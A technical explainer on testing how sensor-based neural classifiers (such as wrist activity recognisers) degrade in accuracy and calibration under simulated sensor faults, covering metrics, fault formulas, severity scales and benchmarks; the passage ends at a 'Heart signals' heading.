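# Testing Neural Network Robustness in Sensor-Based Classification with Data Corruption and Augmentation

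## Sensor classifiers, confidence and calibration

A sensor classifier is a program that assigns each stretch of sensor readings to one of a fixed set of classes. The readings may come from a watch, a heart monitor, a radar, a particle detector or a car. Many of these classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a large number of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples with known labels.

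A robustness test measures how such a network performs as its input gets worse. The tester takes signals with known labels and damages them by a controlled amount, for example with added noise or a slow drift. At each level of damage, the tester records how often the network picks the right class and how high a probability it assigns to its pick. Accuracy can fall to the level of guessing while the probabilities stay close to 1.

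Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that even very good sensors, including accelerometers, give noisy values. A model that receives an input it cannot handle should therefore output something equivalent to "I don't know", but most models in practical use cannot do this.

### From samples to a confidence

An accelerometer worn on the wrist measures acceleration along three axes, perhaps 100 times a second. A classifier might use these readings to decide whether the wearer is walking, running or standing. Software first cuts the readings into equal-length pieces called sensor windows and treats each one as a separate input. *Self-supervised learning for human activity recognition* (Yuan, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used ten-second windows of wrist recordings, with 30 readings a second.

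A short window lets a classifier answer quickly but gives it less data. In *Window Size Impact in Human Activity Recognition*, Banos, Galvez and colleagues (2014) tested windows from a quarter of a second to seven seconds on recordings of 17 volunteers doing 33 fitness exercises, and found the best trade-off between speed and accuracy at one to two seconds. They used older classifiers such as decision trees, so this range is only a guide for neural networks, though it is in line with common practice. UCI HAR, a public dataset recorded with waist-worn phones, has windows of 2.56 seconds, or 128 readings at 50 per second, according to *LightHARNet for smartphone sensor-based human activity recognition using lightweight depthwise attention convolution*.

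A two-second window at 100 readings a second on three axes holds 600 numbers. The network turns these 600 numbers into three scores, one per activity. The scores, called logits, can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

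The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Suppose the logits are 4 for walking, 1 for running and −2 for standing. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 0.14, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, here walking, and that probability, 0.95, is the network's confidence.

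The three probabilities add up to 1 for any input. If the wearer gets on a bicycle, or the signal turns to static, the formula still divides all the probability among walking, running and standing. The formula also does not take into account how often past predictions were correct, so only a check against labelled data can show whether predictions made with 0.95 confidence are right about 95% of the time. Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* that softmax confidence tends to be too high, even for wrong predictions and for inputs unlike the training data.

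### Measuring accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of windows for which the predicted class $\hat{y}_i$ matches the true class $y_i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Written out, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

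$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the accuracy it achieves, and underconfident where confidence falls short of it. Calibration does not require high accuracy. As Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, observes, ten predictions at confidence 0.7 with seven of them correct are perfectly calibrated.

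No finite test set has enough predictions at each exact confidence to check this condition directly, so testers group predictions into bins, for instance all those with confidence between 0.9 and 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

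Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and the mean confidence inside it.

Suppose the wrist classifier labels 100 clean windows and then the same 100 windows with noise added. The figures below are invented, and every confidence is either 0.95 or 0.65 to keep the calculation short.

| Input | Windows | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
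|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 0.95 | 57 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 40 | 0.65 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 90 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

On the clean windows, accuracy is 83% and the ECE is 0. The classifier makes 17 mistakes, which is exactly the number implied by its confidence. On the corrupted windows, accuracy falls to 50% and the ECE rises to 0.405 + 0.015 = 0.42. But mean confidence rises from 0.83 to 0.92, because the noise moves 30 windows from the lower confidence level to the higher one.

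ECE gives the size of the gap but not its direction, so it has to be read alongside mean confidence and accuracy. It also depends on how predictions are binned. If 50 windows have confidence 0.95, another 50 have confidence 0.65, and 80% of each group are correct, putting each group in its own bin gives an ECE of 0.15. Putting them all in one bin gives 0, because the first group's overconfidence cancels the second's underconfidence. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to the choice of bins. A small difference in ECE between two networks therefore means little unless both were binned the same way, though no reasonable choice of bins would hide a gap like the one in the corrupted rows.

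Negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It looks up the probability that the network gave to the true class of each window and averages the negative logarithms:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,\,y_i}$$

Guo and colleagues write the NLL as a sum, without dividing by $n$. It is also called cross-entropy and is the usual training loss for classifiers. Its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct prediction at 0.95 adds 0.05 to the sum. A wrong prediction at 0.95 adds 3.69 if the remaining 0.05 of probability is split evenly between the other two activities. With that even split throughout, the clean windows above have an NLL of 0.50 and the corrupted ones 1.79. A program that ignored the sensor and gave each activity a probability of one third would score 1.10. By this measure,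 the probabilities on the corrupted windows are worse than those uniform ones, even though the predicted class is right half the time, which is better than chance for three equally common activities.

NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a high NLL alone doesn't show which of them is poor. It is now common to report several measures. For example, *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) reports accuracy, NLL and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), with ECE in an appendix.

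Guo and colleagues compared the calibration of two image classifiers on clean data from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The mean confidence of a five-layer network from the 1990s closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had confidence well above its accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent image models they tested were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration also decayed less when the data changed. This overturned, for images, the view accepted for some years that newer networks are worse calibrated. Kalampalikis and colleagues still call neural networks "often miscalibrated" in 2026. All of these experiments used images or, in part of Guo's work, documents. It is sensible to conclude that calibration varies with the architecture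 and has to be measured for each sensor classifier.

Calibration also varies with the data. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct it, divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out examples. Guo and colleagues assume that these examples come from the same distribution as the test data. A network can be well calibrated on clean windows but poorly calibrated on noisy ones, as in the table.

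### Distribution shift and augmentation

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. Balditsyn and colleagues list several kinds that affect activity recognition. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the classes does not, for example when the training volunteers were young and the users are old and swing their arms less. In label shift, the mix of classes changes, for example when a running club starts using the watch. Sample selection bias comes from training data that never represented the population, and in domain shift both the inputs and the classes change. These shifts can greatly reduce performance. Balditsyn and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which models did well on the dataset their training examples came from and much worse on other activity datasets.

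Moving a watch to the other wrist can cause a shift. The motion is the same, but the sensor records it with some signs reversed. *REFIT* (Tang, 2026) calls such a shift silent because the model keeps producing a prediction for every window. The user sees no error message and has no true labels to compare with the predictions. Confidence is then one of the few available signals that something is wrong, so its behaviour under shift matters.

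Deliberately corrupting test signals creates a distribution shift of known kind and size. It is closest to covariate shift, since the windows change while their labels stay the same. The match is not exact, because strong noise can make a standing window look like a walking one. The same readings then no longer indicate the same class as they did in training, and no classifier could recover all of the lost accuracy.

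Augmentation means adding altered or synthetic examples to the training data. An engineer who expects watches to be worn crookedly can add rotated copies of the training windows. Another method, mixup, blends pairs of examples and their labels. Some authors also use the word for altering test data, which tests a trained classifier without changing it. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) augments both training and test data.

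### Four meanings of "corruption"

The word "corruption" is used even more loosely. *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning* (2024) applies it to missing values, noisy inputs, noisy labels and adversarial perturbations, so for the wrist classifier it could mean any of these four.

- **Altered test inputs.** The network learned from clean windows, and then the strap works loose or the electronics add noise. The true label is unchanged. Robustness tests of the kind described above imitate this situation.
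- **Altered training inputs.** The labels are right, but the windows the network learns from are damaged. Networks can tolerate a surprising amount of this. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced three quarters of the pixels in each training image of handwritten digits with random values, and small networks still classified 80–90% of clean test digits correctly. That result concerns images and clean test data. It says nothing about a network that learned from clean inputs and then meets damaged ones.
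- **Wrong labels.** The signal is fine, but an annotator marked running as walking. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sorts such errors by what they depend on: on nothing, on the true class, or on the features of the example as well. Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured accuracy, so a robustness test needs clean ones.
- **Adversarial perturbations.** Someone searches for a small change to the input that makes this particular network fail. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, define adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class of the attacker's choice, often with only a minimal perturbation. They put attacks on the training data in a separate category, poisoning.

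### Average case and worst case

Random faults and deliberate attacks both change the test input, but they call for different measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set them against each other in the paper that introduced the best-known corruption benchmark for images. Let $f$ be the classifier, $D$ the distribution of clean examples $(x, y)$, and $C$ a set of corruptions, each of which turns an input $x$ into a damaged input $c(x)$. Corruption robustness is

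$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\bigl[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl(f(c(x)) = y\bigr)\bigr]$$

that is, accuracy on corrupted inputs, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl(f(x+\delta) = y\bigr)$$

where $\delta$ is a perturbation added to the input and $b$ is a small limit on its size. The average has become a minimum. Read literally, the second formula applies one perturbation to every input. Attackers usually compute a new one for each input, and the quantity of interest is then the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted $\delta$.

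Average-case and adversarial robustness can differ greatly. Suppose the wrist classifier gets a window right under 999 of 1,000 random noise patterns and wrong under the last. The window counts as 99.9% correct in the average-case measure, but as a failure in the adversarial one if an attacker can find the last pattern. According to Siedel and colleagues, improving one kind of robustness gives only limited or selective help with the other. Writing about the safety of machinery, they treat adversarial robustness as mainly a security matter and prefer the average-case measure because it can be used to estimate how often a system will fail.

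The accuracy of that estimate depends on the set $C$. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark score gives 15 image corruptions equal weight. For a wrist sensor, there may be no reliable figures on how often straps slip or readings drop out, and a fault missing from $C$ has no effect on the estimate.

Neither formula includes the network's confidence, so the corrupted windows in the table would score 50% whether that confidence was 0.95 or 0.50. A corruption test therefore has to measure, at each level of damage, both whether the classifier stays right and whether its confidence falls when it is wrong. Accuracy on corrupted inputs measures the first, but the second requires mean confidence, ECE or NLL on the same inputs.

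Whether a safeguard based on confidence will work depends on the second answer. Suppose the watch discards every window with a confidence below 0.9. It keeps 60 windows from the clean signal, 3 of them misclassified, and 90 from the corrupted signal, 45 of them misclassified.

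## Building corruptions of increasing severity

A robustness test requires data corrupted by known amounts, which recordings of real faults rarely provide. A recording from a body-worn sensor might show the effects of one loose strap and one flat battery, each at a single unknown strength, with no clean recording of the same period for comparison. Testers therefore simulate faults with a formula that includes a severity parameter, which sets the fault's strength. A plot of accuracy or confidence against severity is called a degradation curve.

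### Formulas for sensor faults

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz et al., 2026) and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) define most of the faults in the table below. Both papers draw on older catalogues of faults that engineers had observed in aerospace sensors and sensor networks. The rows for correlated noise and rotation use standard signal models. In the table, $x_t$ is the clean reading of one channel at step $t$, and $t$ runs from 0 to $T-1$.

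| Corruption | Corrupted reading | Typical cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | $x_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2)$ | Failing electronics, interference | Noise level $\sigma_n$ |
| Correlated noise | $x_{t,c} + \sigma_n(\sqrt{r}\,u_t + \sqrt{1-r}\,v_{t,c})$ | Shared power supply | $\sigma_n$, correlation $r$ |
| Constant offset | $x_t + b$ | Calibration error | Size of $b$ |
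| Slow drift | $x_t + b\,\frac{t}{T-1}$ | Warming, ageing | Final offset $b$ |
| Gain change | $a\,x_t$ | Wear, wrong sensitivity setting | Distance of $a$ from 1 |
| Clipping | $\min(h, \max(-h, x_t))$ | Motion beyond the sensor's range | Lower limit $h$ is worse |
| Stuck value | $x_p$ at every step after $p$ | Frozen converter or software | Length of the stretch |
| Missing samples | A fill value at some steps | Radio dropouts | Share of readings lost |
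| Lost channel | A fill value at every step | Broken wire, flat battery | Number of channels |
| Time jitter | $x(t + \delta_t)$, with random $\delta_t$ | Irregular sampling clock | Spread of $\delta_t$ |
| Delay | $x_{t-\tau}$ | Slow transmission, clocks out of step | Lag $\tau$ |
| Rotation | $R\,\mathbf{x}_t$, for all three axes at once | Strap turning on the wrist | Angle of $R$ |

Names for faults vary between authors. Windmann and colleagues use "drift" for a constant offset, which Brandt and colleagues call "bias", so two results for "drift" may concern different faults.

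In the row for correlated noise, $u_t$ is noise that all channels share and $v_{t,c}$ is noise private to channel $c$, both with standard deviation 1. Correlation makes the noise harder for a network to average away. The mean of three channels has 58% of the noise standard deviation of a single channel when the noise is independent, but 93% when the correlation is 0.8.

A network needs a full window of readings, so any missing reading has to be replaced. Windmann and colleagues repeat the last valid one, which is common practice in live systems. The network then receives a flat stretch, just as it does when a sensor sticks, with no marker to show that data are missing. Filling with zeros produces a sudden jump instead. A test should fill gaps the way the deployed software does, since the network may handle one method and not the other.

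To simulate timing faults, testers interpolate readings for moments when the sensor took none. Windmann and colleagues use interpolation to stretch or compress half of the window. Stretching the readings 1, 3, 5, 7 by a factor of two gives 1, 2, 3, 4, so the motion appears to run at half speed. A delay does the most harm when it affects only some channels, because if all of them lag equally, the classifier gets a slightly earlier window.

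Rotation covers a watch that has turned on the wrist. A watch that has slid up the arm is harder to imitate because it records a different motion. If the forearm is rigid and $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector from the old position to the new one, the acceleration changes from $\mathbf{a}$ to

$$\mathbf{a} + \boldsymbol{\alpha} \times \mathbf{r} + \boldsymbol{\omega} \times (\boldsymbol{\omega} \times \mathbf{r})$$

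where $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ is the arm's angular velocity and $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ is the rate at which that velocity changes. For an arm swinging at 5 radians a second, a slide of 10 cm along the arm changes the reading by 2.5 m/s² through the last term alone, about a quarter of gravity. The tester needs gyroscope data to compute this, and the formula does not help with a phone that moves from the hand to a trouser pocket.

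A classifier may tolerate one of these faults but not another. *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared groups of hand-designed summary features, such as measures of a signal's frequency content, under Gaussian noise, rotation and time shifts. Some groups stayed fairly stable while others changed sharply under particular perturbations.

### Units of severity

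For noise, offset and drift, the simplest unit is the channel's standard deviation $\sigma$. Engineers often prefer the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the power $P$ is the mean squared value. Take noise with a standard deviation of $0.2\sigma$. If the signal's mean is zero, its power is $\sigma^2$ and the noise power is $0.04\sigma^2$. The ratio is 25, and $10 \log_{10} 25$ is about 14 dB. A lower SNR means stronger noise, and each doubling of the noise level takes off 6 dB.

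Brandt and colleagues and Windmann and colleagues both standardise each channel, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both then number severity from 0 to 1. The numbers do not match, as a conversion of their noise settings shows:

| Noise level | SNR | Severity in Brandt and colleagues | Severity in Windmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 14.0 dB | 0.07 | 0.2 |
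| 0.5σ | 6.0 dB | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 1σ | 0 dB | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3σ | −9.5 dB | 1 | Outside the range |

A signal-to-noise ratio in decibels depends on whether the mean is subtracted before the signal's power is computed. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025), which tests a fault classifier for the spinning wheels that turn a satellite, does not subtract it. Including the mean raises the ratio considerably when the signal has a large constant part. Suppose one axis of an accelerometer averages 1 g because of gravity, with a standard deviation of 0.3 g. Noise of 0.06 g is then $0.2\sigma$, or 14 dB with the mean removed. With the mean included, the signal power is 1.09 and the noise power 0.0036, which gives about 25 dB for the same noise.

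It also matters whether $\sigma$ describes the whole training set or a single window. A window of standing still might vary by only 0.02 g. The same 0.06 g of noise is three times as large as that variation, an SNR of −9.5 dB, but in a running window that varies by 0.6 g the SNR is 20 dB. Scaling the noise to each window keeps the SNR constant, but it also makes the noise fall when the wearer stops moving. Electronic noise usually doesn't do this, because the circuit adds about the same amount whatever the wearer does.

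SNR can also measure the severity of some other faults, such as a change in gain. If the gain changes by a fraction $e$, the error is $e$ times the signal, so the SNR is $-20 \log_{10} e$ dB, and a 10% change gives 20 dB. Longuet and colleagues could not compute an SNR for missing samples, so they used the share of readings removed at random, from 0.1% to 50%. This share does not describe how the gaps are arranged. If a two-second window of 200 readings loses 40 scattered readings, interpolation can restore most of the signal. Losing a single block of 40 removes 0.4 seconds, which is most of a walking step.

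*CARE* (2025), a study of activity recognition from sensors around the home, varies severity through two percentages, the share of test samples it corrupts and the share of events in each of those samples that it resets to defaults such as "OFF". When both are 5%, 95% of the samples stay clean, so average accuracy would barely change even if the classifier got every corrupted sample wrong. The study also simulates moved sensors by adding Gaussian noise to their coordinates.

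How lost channels are grouped matters as well as how many are lost. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion* (2026), a study of activity recognition from wearables, groups channels by axis, sensor type and wearable device, and sets noise levels using a schedule of SNR values. It is one of the closer precedents for a classifier test, but it leaves out drift, clipping, calibration errors and clock misalignment, and states that performance under those faults is untested.

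### The ImageNet-C pattern and its critics

Testing each corruption type at several fixed severities became standard with ImageNet-C, a 2019 image benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They applied 15 corruption types at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, producing 75 corrupted versions of every image. The types fall into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and most have a physical cause. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each image gets a different fog pattern.

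Their score for a corruption type $c$ adds up a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The division stops hard corruptions from dominating the average over the 15 types. A second score subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, which can reverse a ranking. For example, a network whose error rises from 10% to 40% does better on the first score than one whose error rises from 30% to 42%, but much worse on the second.

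Hendrycks and Dietterich also set a rule that researchers should not train on the test corruptions, and should say so clearly if they do. Researchers may still use other distortions and standard augmentation. The test is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on, and the rule applies equally well to sensor data.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, criticize the five levels because one parameter value can have opposite effects on two images. For example, brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a bright one. They therefore measured severity by the change in perceived quality, using an existing formula that estimates how much visual information remains. Their scale runs continuously from 0, for the original image, to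 1, when no visual information remains. They chose corruption parameters at random, placed each corrupted image on the scale, fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against severity, and calculated the area under it.

For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions examined, the five levels covered only 33% to 59% of the continuous severity scale. Gaussian noise had almost no images in the milder half. This changed some rankings. One network outperformed a close variant on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but did worse than the variant over the continuous range.

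*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a different problem in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller companion to ImageNet-C. At the same severity level, accuracy could differ by more than 40 percentage points between corruption types. Level 1 was so mild that a standard network, ResNet-18, still reached about 95%, which left almost no room to measure an improvement. Hu, Jin and colleagues reset every level so that ResNet accuracy falls in similar steps for all 15 types, from about 85% at level 1 to about 50% at level 5.

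A perceptual severity scale is hard to apply to sensor data, because people do not recognise activities from accelerometer traces the way they recognise objects in photographs. Testers can instead choose severities at which a reference classifier reaches set accuracies. But this makes all corruptions equally difficult at each level, so the results no longer show which fault is the most harmful, and the difficulty is equal only for the reference classifier. With levels tuned on ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50 scored between 40% and 57% at level 5, depending on the corruption. Testers should therefore also report severity in physical units, such as 0.06 g of noise, which do not depend on any network.

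### Two sensor-fault benchmarks from 2026

The benchmarks behind the table of faults apply this pattern to sensor data, but neither tests a classifier. MuViS-C, by Brandt and colleagues, covers regression, such as estimating heart rate from a wristband or tyre temperature from vehicle data. SensorFault-Bench, by Windmann and colleagues, covers forecasting, such as predicting air pollution or the output of a wind turbine over the next six hours. Both measure squared error, and their results provide no evidence about a classifier's accuracy or confidence. Their fault designs can still be used to test classifiers, because the faults change only the input window.

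MuViS-C uses ten sensor faults, including most of those in the table plus random spikes and a curved drift. It applies each fault to one channel at a time, at 20 severities. A window with six channels therefore gets 1,200 tests, which show which sensor a model depends on. At full severity, noise and offset reach three standard deviations, which engineers conventionally treat as anomalous. Brandt and colleagues say it is an open question whether another limit would change the ranking of models.

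The severities are not comparable between faults. In the hard version of clipping, the limit shrinks to zero at severity 1, which leaves a flat line at the channel's mean. Setting a channel to a fixed value produces the same flat line at severity 0. The degradation curve for the fixed-value fault therefore starts with the channel's information already gone, so it needs a separate point for clean data.

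Brandt and colleagues also record the lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes a model no better than always predicting the training average. Every model they tested reached that point under at least one fault. An average over all faults would hide a failure that one fault causes at low severity. A test for classifiers could record the lowest severity at which accuracy falls to that of always predicting the most common class.

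SensorFault-Bench has eight faults, including the timing faults that MuViS-C lacks. It draws a random severity for each test window and averages over the whole range. For faults confined to some of the channels, severity also sets how many of them fail. With $m$ continuous channels, the number at severity $s > 0$ is

$$1 + \bigl\lfloor s\,(\lceil m/2 \rceil - 1) \bigr\rfloor$$

where the brackets round down and up. With six channels, one is faulty at low severity, two from severity 0.5 and three at severity 1. A kink in a degradation curve at 0.5 could then come from the extra channel and not from stronger damage, so a classifier test should vary the two separately. It should still include joint failures, which MuViS-C leaves for future work. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature channel at once.

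They also list fault sizes from earlier studies, which can help a tester choose limits. Reported offsets in aerospace sensors ranged from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value, and gain factors ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Their own limits are stress settings, not estimates of how often faults occur. They warn that the same severity level can mean different physical fault sizes in different sensor types. Their use of a separate set of seven faults only for training is also worth copying, because a model trained on faults is then still tested on different ones.

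### Whether the label survives

All of these tests assume that corrupting the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. This is safe in forecasting, because the answer is a later measurement that a fault in the input cannot alter. For an activity classifier, the assumption holds in one sense, because a runner whose sensor loses sensitivity is still running, but the corrupted readings may be the same as a walker's.

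In *An Enhanced Ensemble Deep Neural Network Approach for Elderly Fall Detection System*, Mohammad, Anwary and colleagues (2023) write that scaling acceleration in training data may change the label, because motion intensity distinguishes some classes, though small changes may preserve the label. They multiplied each window by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so about 95% of the factors fall between 0.8 and 1.2.

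A tester has to set the limit for each corruption with the classes in mind. The strongest gain fault in SensorFault-Bench, for example, multiplies the signal by 0.25. If running swings the reading by 1.2 g and walking by 0.4 g, running at that gain swings it by only 0.3 g, less than uncorrupted walking. The faster rhythm of running still separates the two, unless the tester also stretches the signal in time. Rotation has little effect on the difference between walking and running, but it can make standing look like lying down, because the direction of gravity is the main evidence for posture.

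Enough noise hides the evidence for every class, and how much is enough depends on the length of the window. Suppose two equally common activities each produce a fixed pattern, and the patterns differ by $d$ at each of $n$ readings. With independent Gaussian noise, the best possible classifier is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,d}{2\sigma_n}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 200 readings and a difference of half a standard deviation, noise of $1\sigma$ leaves the best accuracy above 99.9%. At $3\sigma$ it is 88%, and at $10\sigma$ only 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Real movements vary in timing and shape, so the true limits are lower. The calculation does show that a trace can look like static while a good deal of evidence remains in it.

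Human performance is an imperfect guide to whether a corrupted input still contains enough evidence to classify it. Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images from 7,718 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point. Under heavy noise, in the last fifth of the scale, the most robust networks recognised images that most people no longer could. For sensor data, a practical check is to train a second classifier on windows with the same corruption and severity. If it does well on new corrupted windows, the evidence is still there, but if it does badly, either the evidence may be gone or the classifier may be poor.

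Corruptions severe enough to remove all evidence of the activity are still useful for testing calibration. No classifier can be accurate on them, but a well-calibrated one would lower its confidence to about one third if there are three equally common activities. The results are harder to interpret when a runner's signal is weakened until it looks like walking. A network that confidently answers "walking" counts as overconfident in the test, although its answer is reasonable for the readings it received.

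### Before or after normalisation

Most classifiers normalise their input, and the result of a test can depend on whether the corruption comes before or after that step. Some systems rescale each window by its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - m}{d}$$

Suppose a fault changes every reading to $a x_t + b$, with $a$ positive. The window's mean becomes $am + b$ and its standard deviation $ad$, so

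$$z'_t = \frac{(a x_t + b) - (am + b)}{ad} = \frac{x_t - m}{d} = z_t$$

If the tester adds a gain or offset fault before each window is normalised, normalisation removes it. The network then receives the same numbers as before, and the degradation curve is flat however severe the fault. If the tester adds the same fault after normalisation, it stays in the input, and the curve may fall steeply. Normalising each window also removes a drift that takes hours, because the drift is practically constant within a two-second window. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) reports that, for a classifier of workout activities, normalising each window cancelled changes in the gravity component between sessions and improved the validation score by half a percentage point over one fixed scaling for all data.

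The drawback of per-window scaling is that it also removes real differences in intensity and magnifies the noise in quiet windows. In the standing window that varies by 0.02 g, noise of 0.06 g accounts for 90% of the variance after normalisation. The benefit also does not hold for every task. In SensorFault-Bench, a method that normalises each window and then restores the original mean and scale in the forecast increased the average worst-fault error on all four datasets. One likely reason is that restoring the mean brings back an offset that had been removed from the input, which does not happen in a classifier because it has no restoring step.

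Other systems subtract a fixed mean $\mu$ and divide by a fixed $\sigma$, both taken from the training set. Gain and offset faults then reach the network, but in a different form. A gain of $a$ on the raw signal turns a standardised reading $z$ into

$$a z + \frac{(a-1)\mu}{\sigma}$$

For the accelerometer axis with a mean of 1 g and a standard deviation of 0.3 g, a 10% gain error stretches the signal by 10% and shifts its mean by a third of a standard deviation. Both 2026 benchmarks add their faults after standardisation, when the mean is zero, so the same error would cause no shift. A real sensor with a range of ±2 g would also clip this axis unevenly, at 1 g above the mean and 3 g below it, while the clipping in MuViS-C is symmetric about the mean.

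A benchmark with many datasets needs to corrupt standardised data so that severities are comparable between datasets. Someone testing a single device can instead corrupt the raw recording in physical units, before the software cuts it into windows, and then run the normal processing, including any filters, with the original training statistics. Mohammad and colleagues, for example, used fall recordings that had been filtered to remove high-frequency noise before normalisation. Noise added after such a filter reaches the network at full strength, although the filter would have removed part of it in the working device.

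## How accuracy falls as a signal is corrupted

Accuracy often stays nearly flat under mild corruption, drops over a fairly narrow range of severities, and then levels off. A few numbers can summarize this degradation curve, but some of them can be misleading on their own.

### Reading the curve

Let $A(s)$ be the accuracy at severity $s$, so that $A(0)$ is the accuracy on clean data. The slope between two tested severities is the change in accuracy divided by the change in severity. If the wrist classifier scores 90% under noise of $0.5\sigma$ and 80% under $1\sigma$, it loses 20 percentage points per $\sigma$ in that range. The slope and the shape of the curve depend on the unit of severity. The step from $0.5\sigma$ to $1\sigma$ is as long as the step from $0.05\sigma$ to $0.1\sigma$ in decibels, but ten times as long in units of $\sigma$.

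The breaking point is the lowest severity at which accuracy falls below a limit the tester chose beforehand. With a limit of 85%, this classifier's breaking point is between $0.5\sigma$ and $1\sigma$, and narrowing that range requires tests at levels in between.

The floor is the accuracy that remains when the network can no longer use the signal. For three equally common activities, it is one third. If 60% of the test windows are walking, a program that always answers "walking" scores 60%, so a network that scores 62% gains almost nothing from the damaged signal. If heavy noise instead makes the network always answer "running", and only 10% of the windows are running, it scores 10%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class, doesn't depend on how common each class is, so any constant answer scores one divided by the number of classes.

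Testers often summarise a curve by the retention ratio $A(s)/A(0)$, the share of clean accuracy that remains. The invented figures below show the problem with using this ratio to choose a network.

| Noise | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 75% |
| 0.5σ | 90% | 73% |
| 1σ | 80% | 69% |
| 2σ | 66% | 62% |
| Retention ratio at 2σ | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Network B has the better ratio but is less accurate at every severity. Its ratio is still better, at 0.69 to 0.53, after subtracting the floor of 33% from each accuracy before dividing. A program that always answers "walking" has a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio measures how sensitive a network is to the corruption, so someone choosing between two networks should compare $A(s)$ directly.

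### Heart signals

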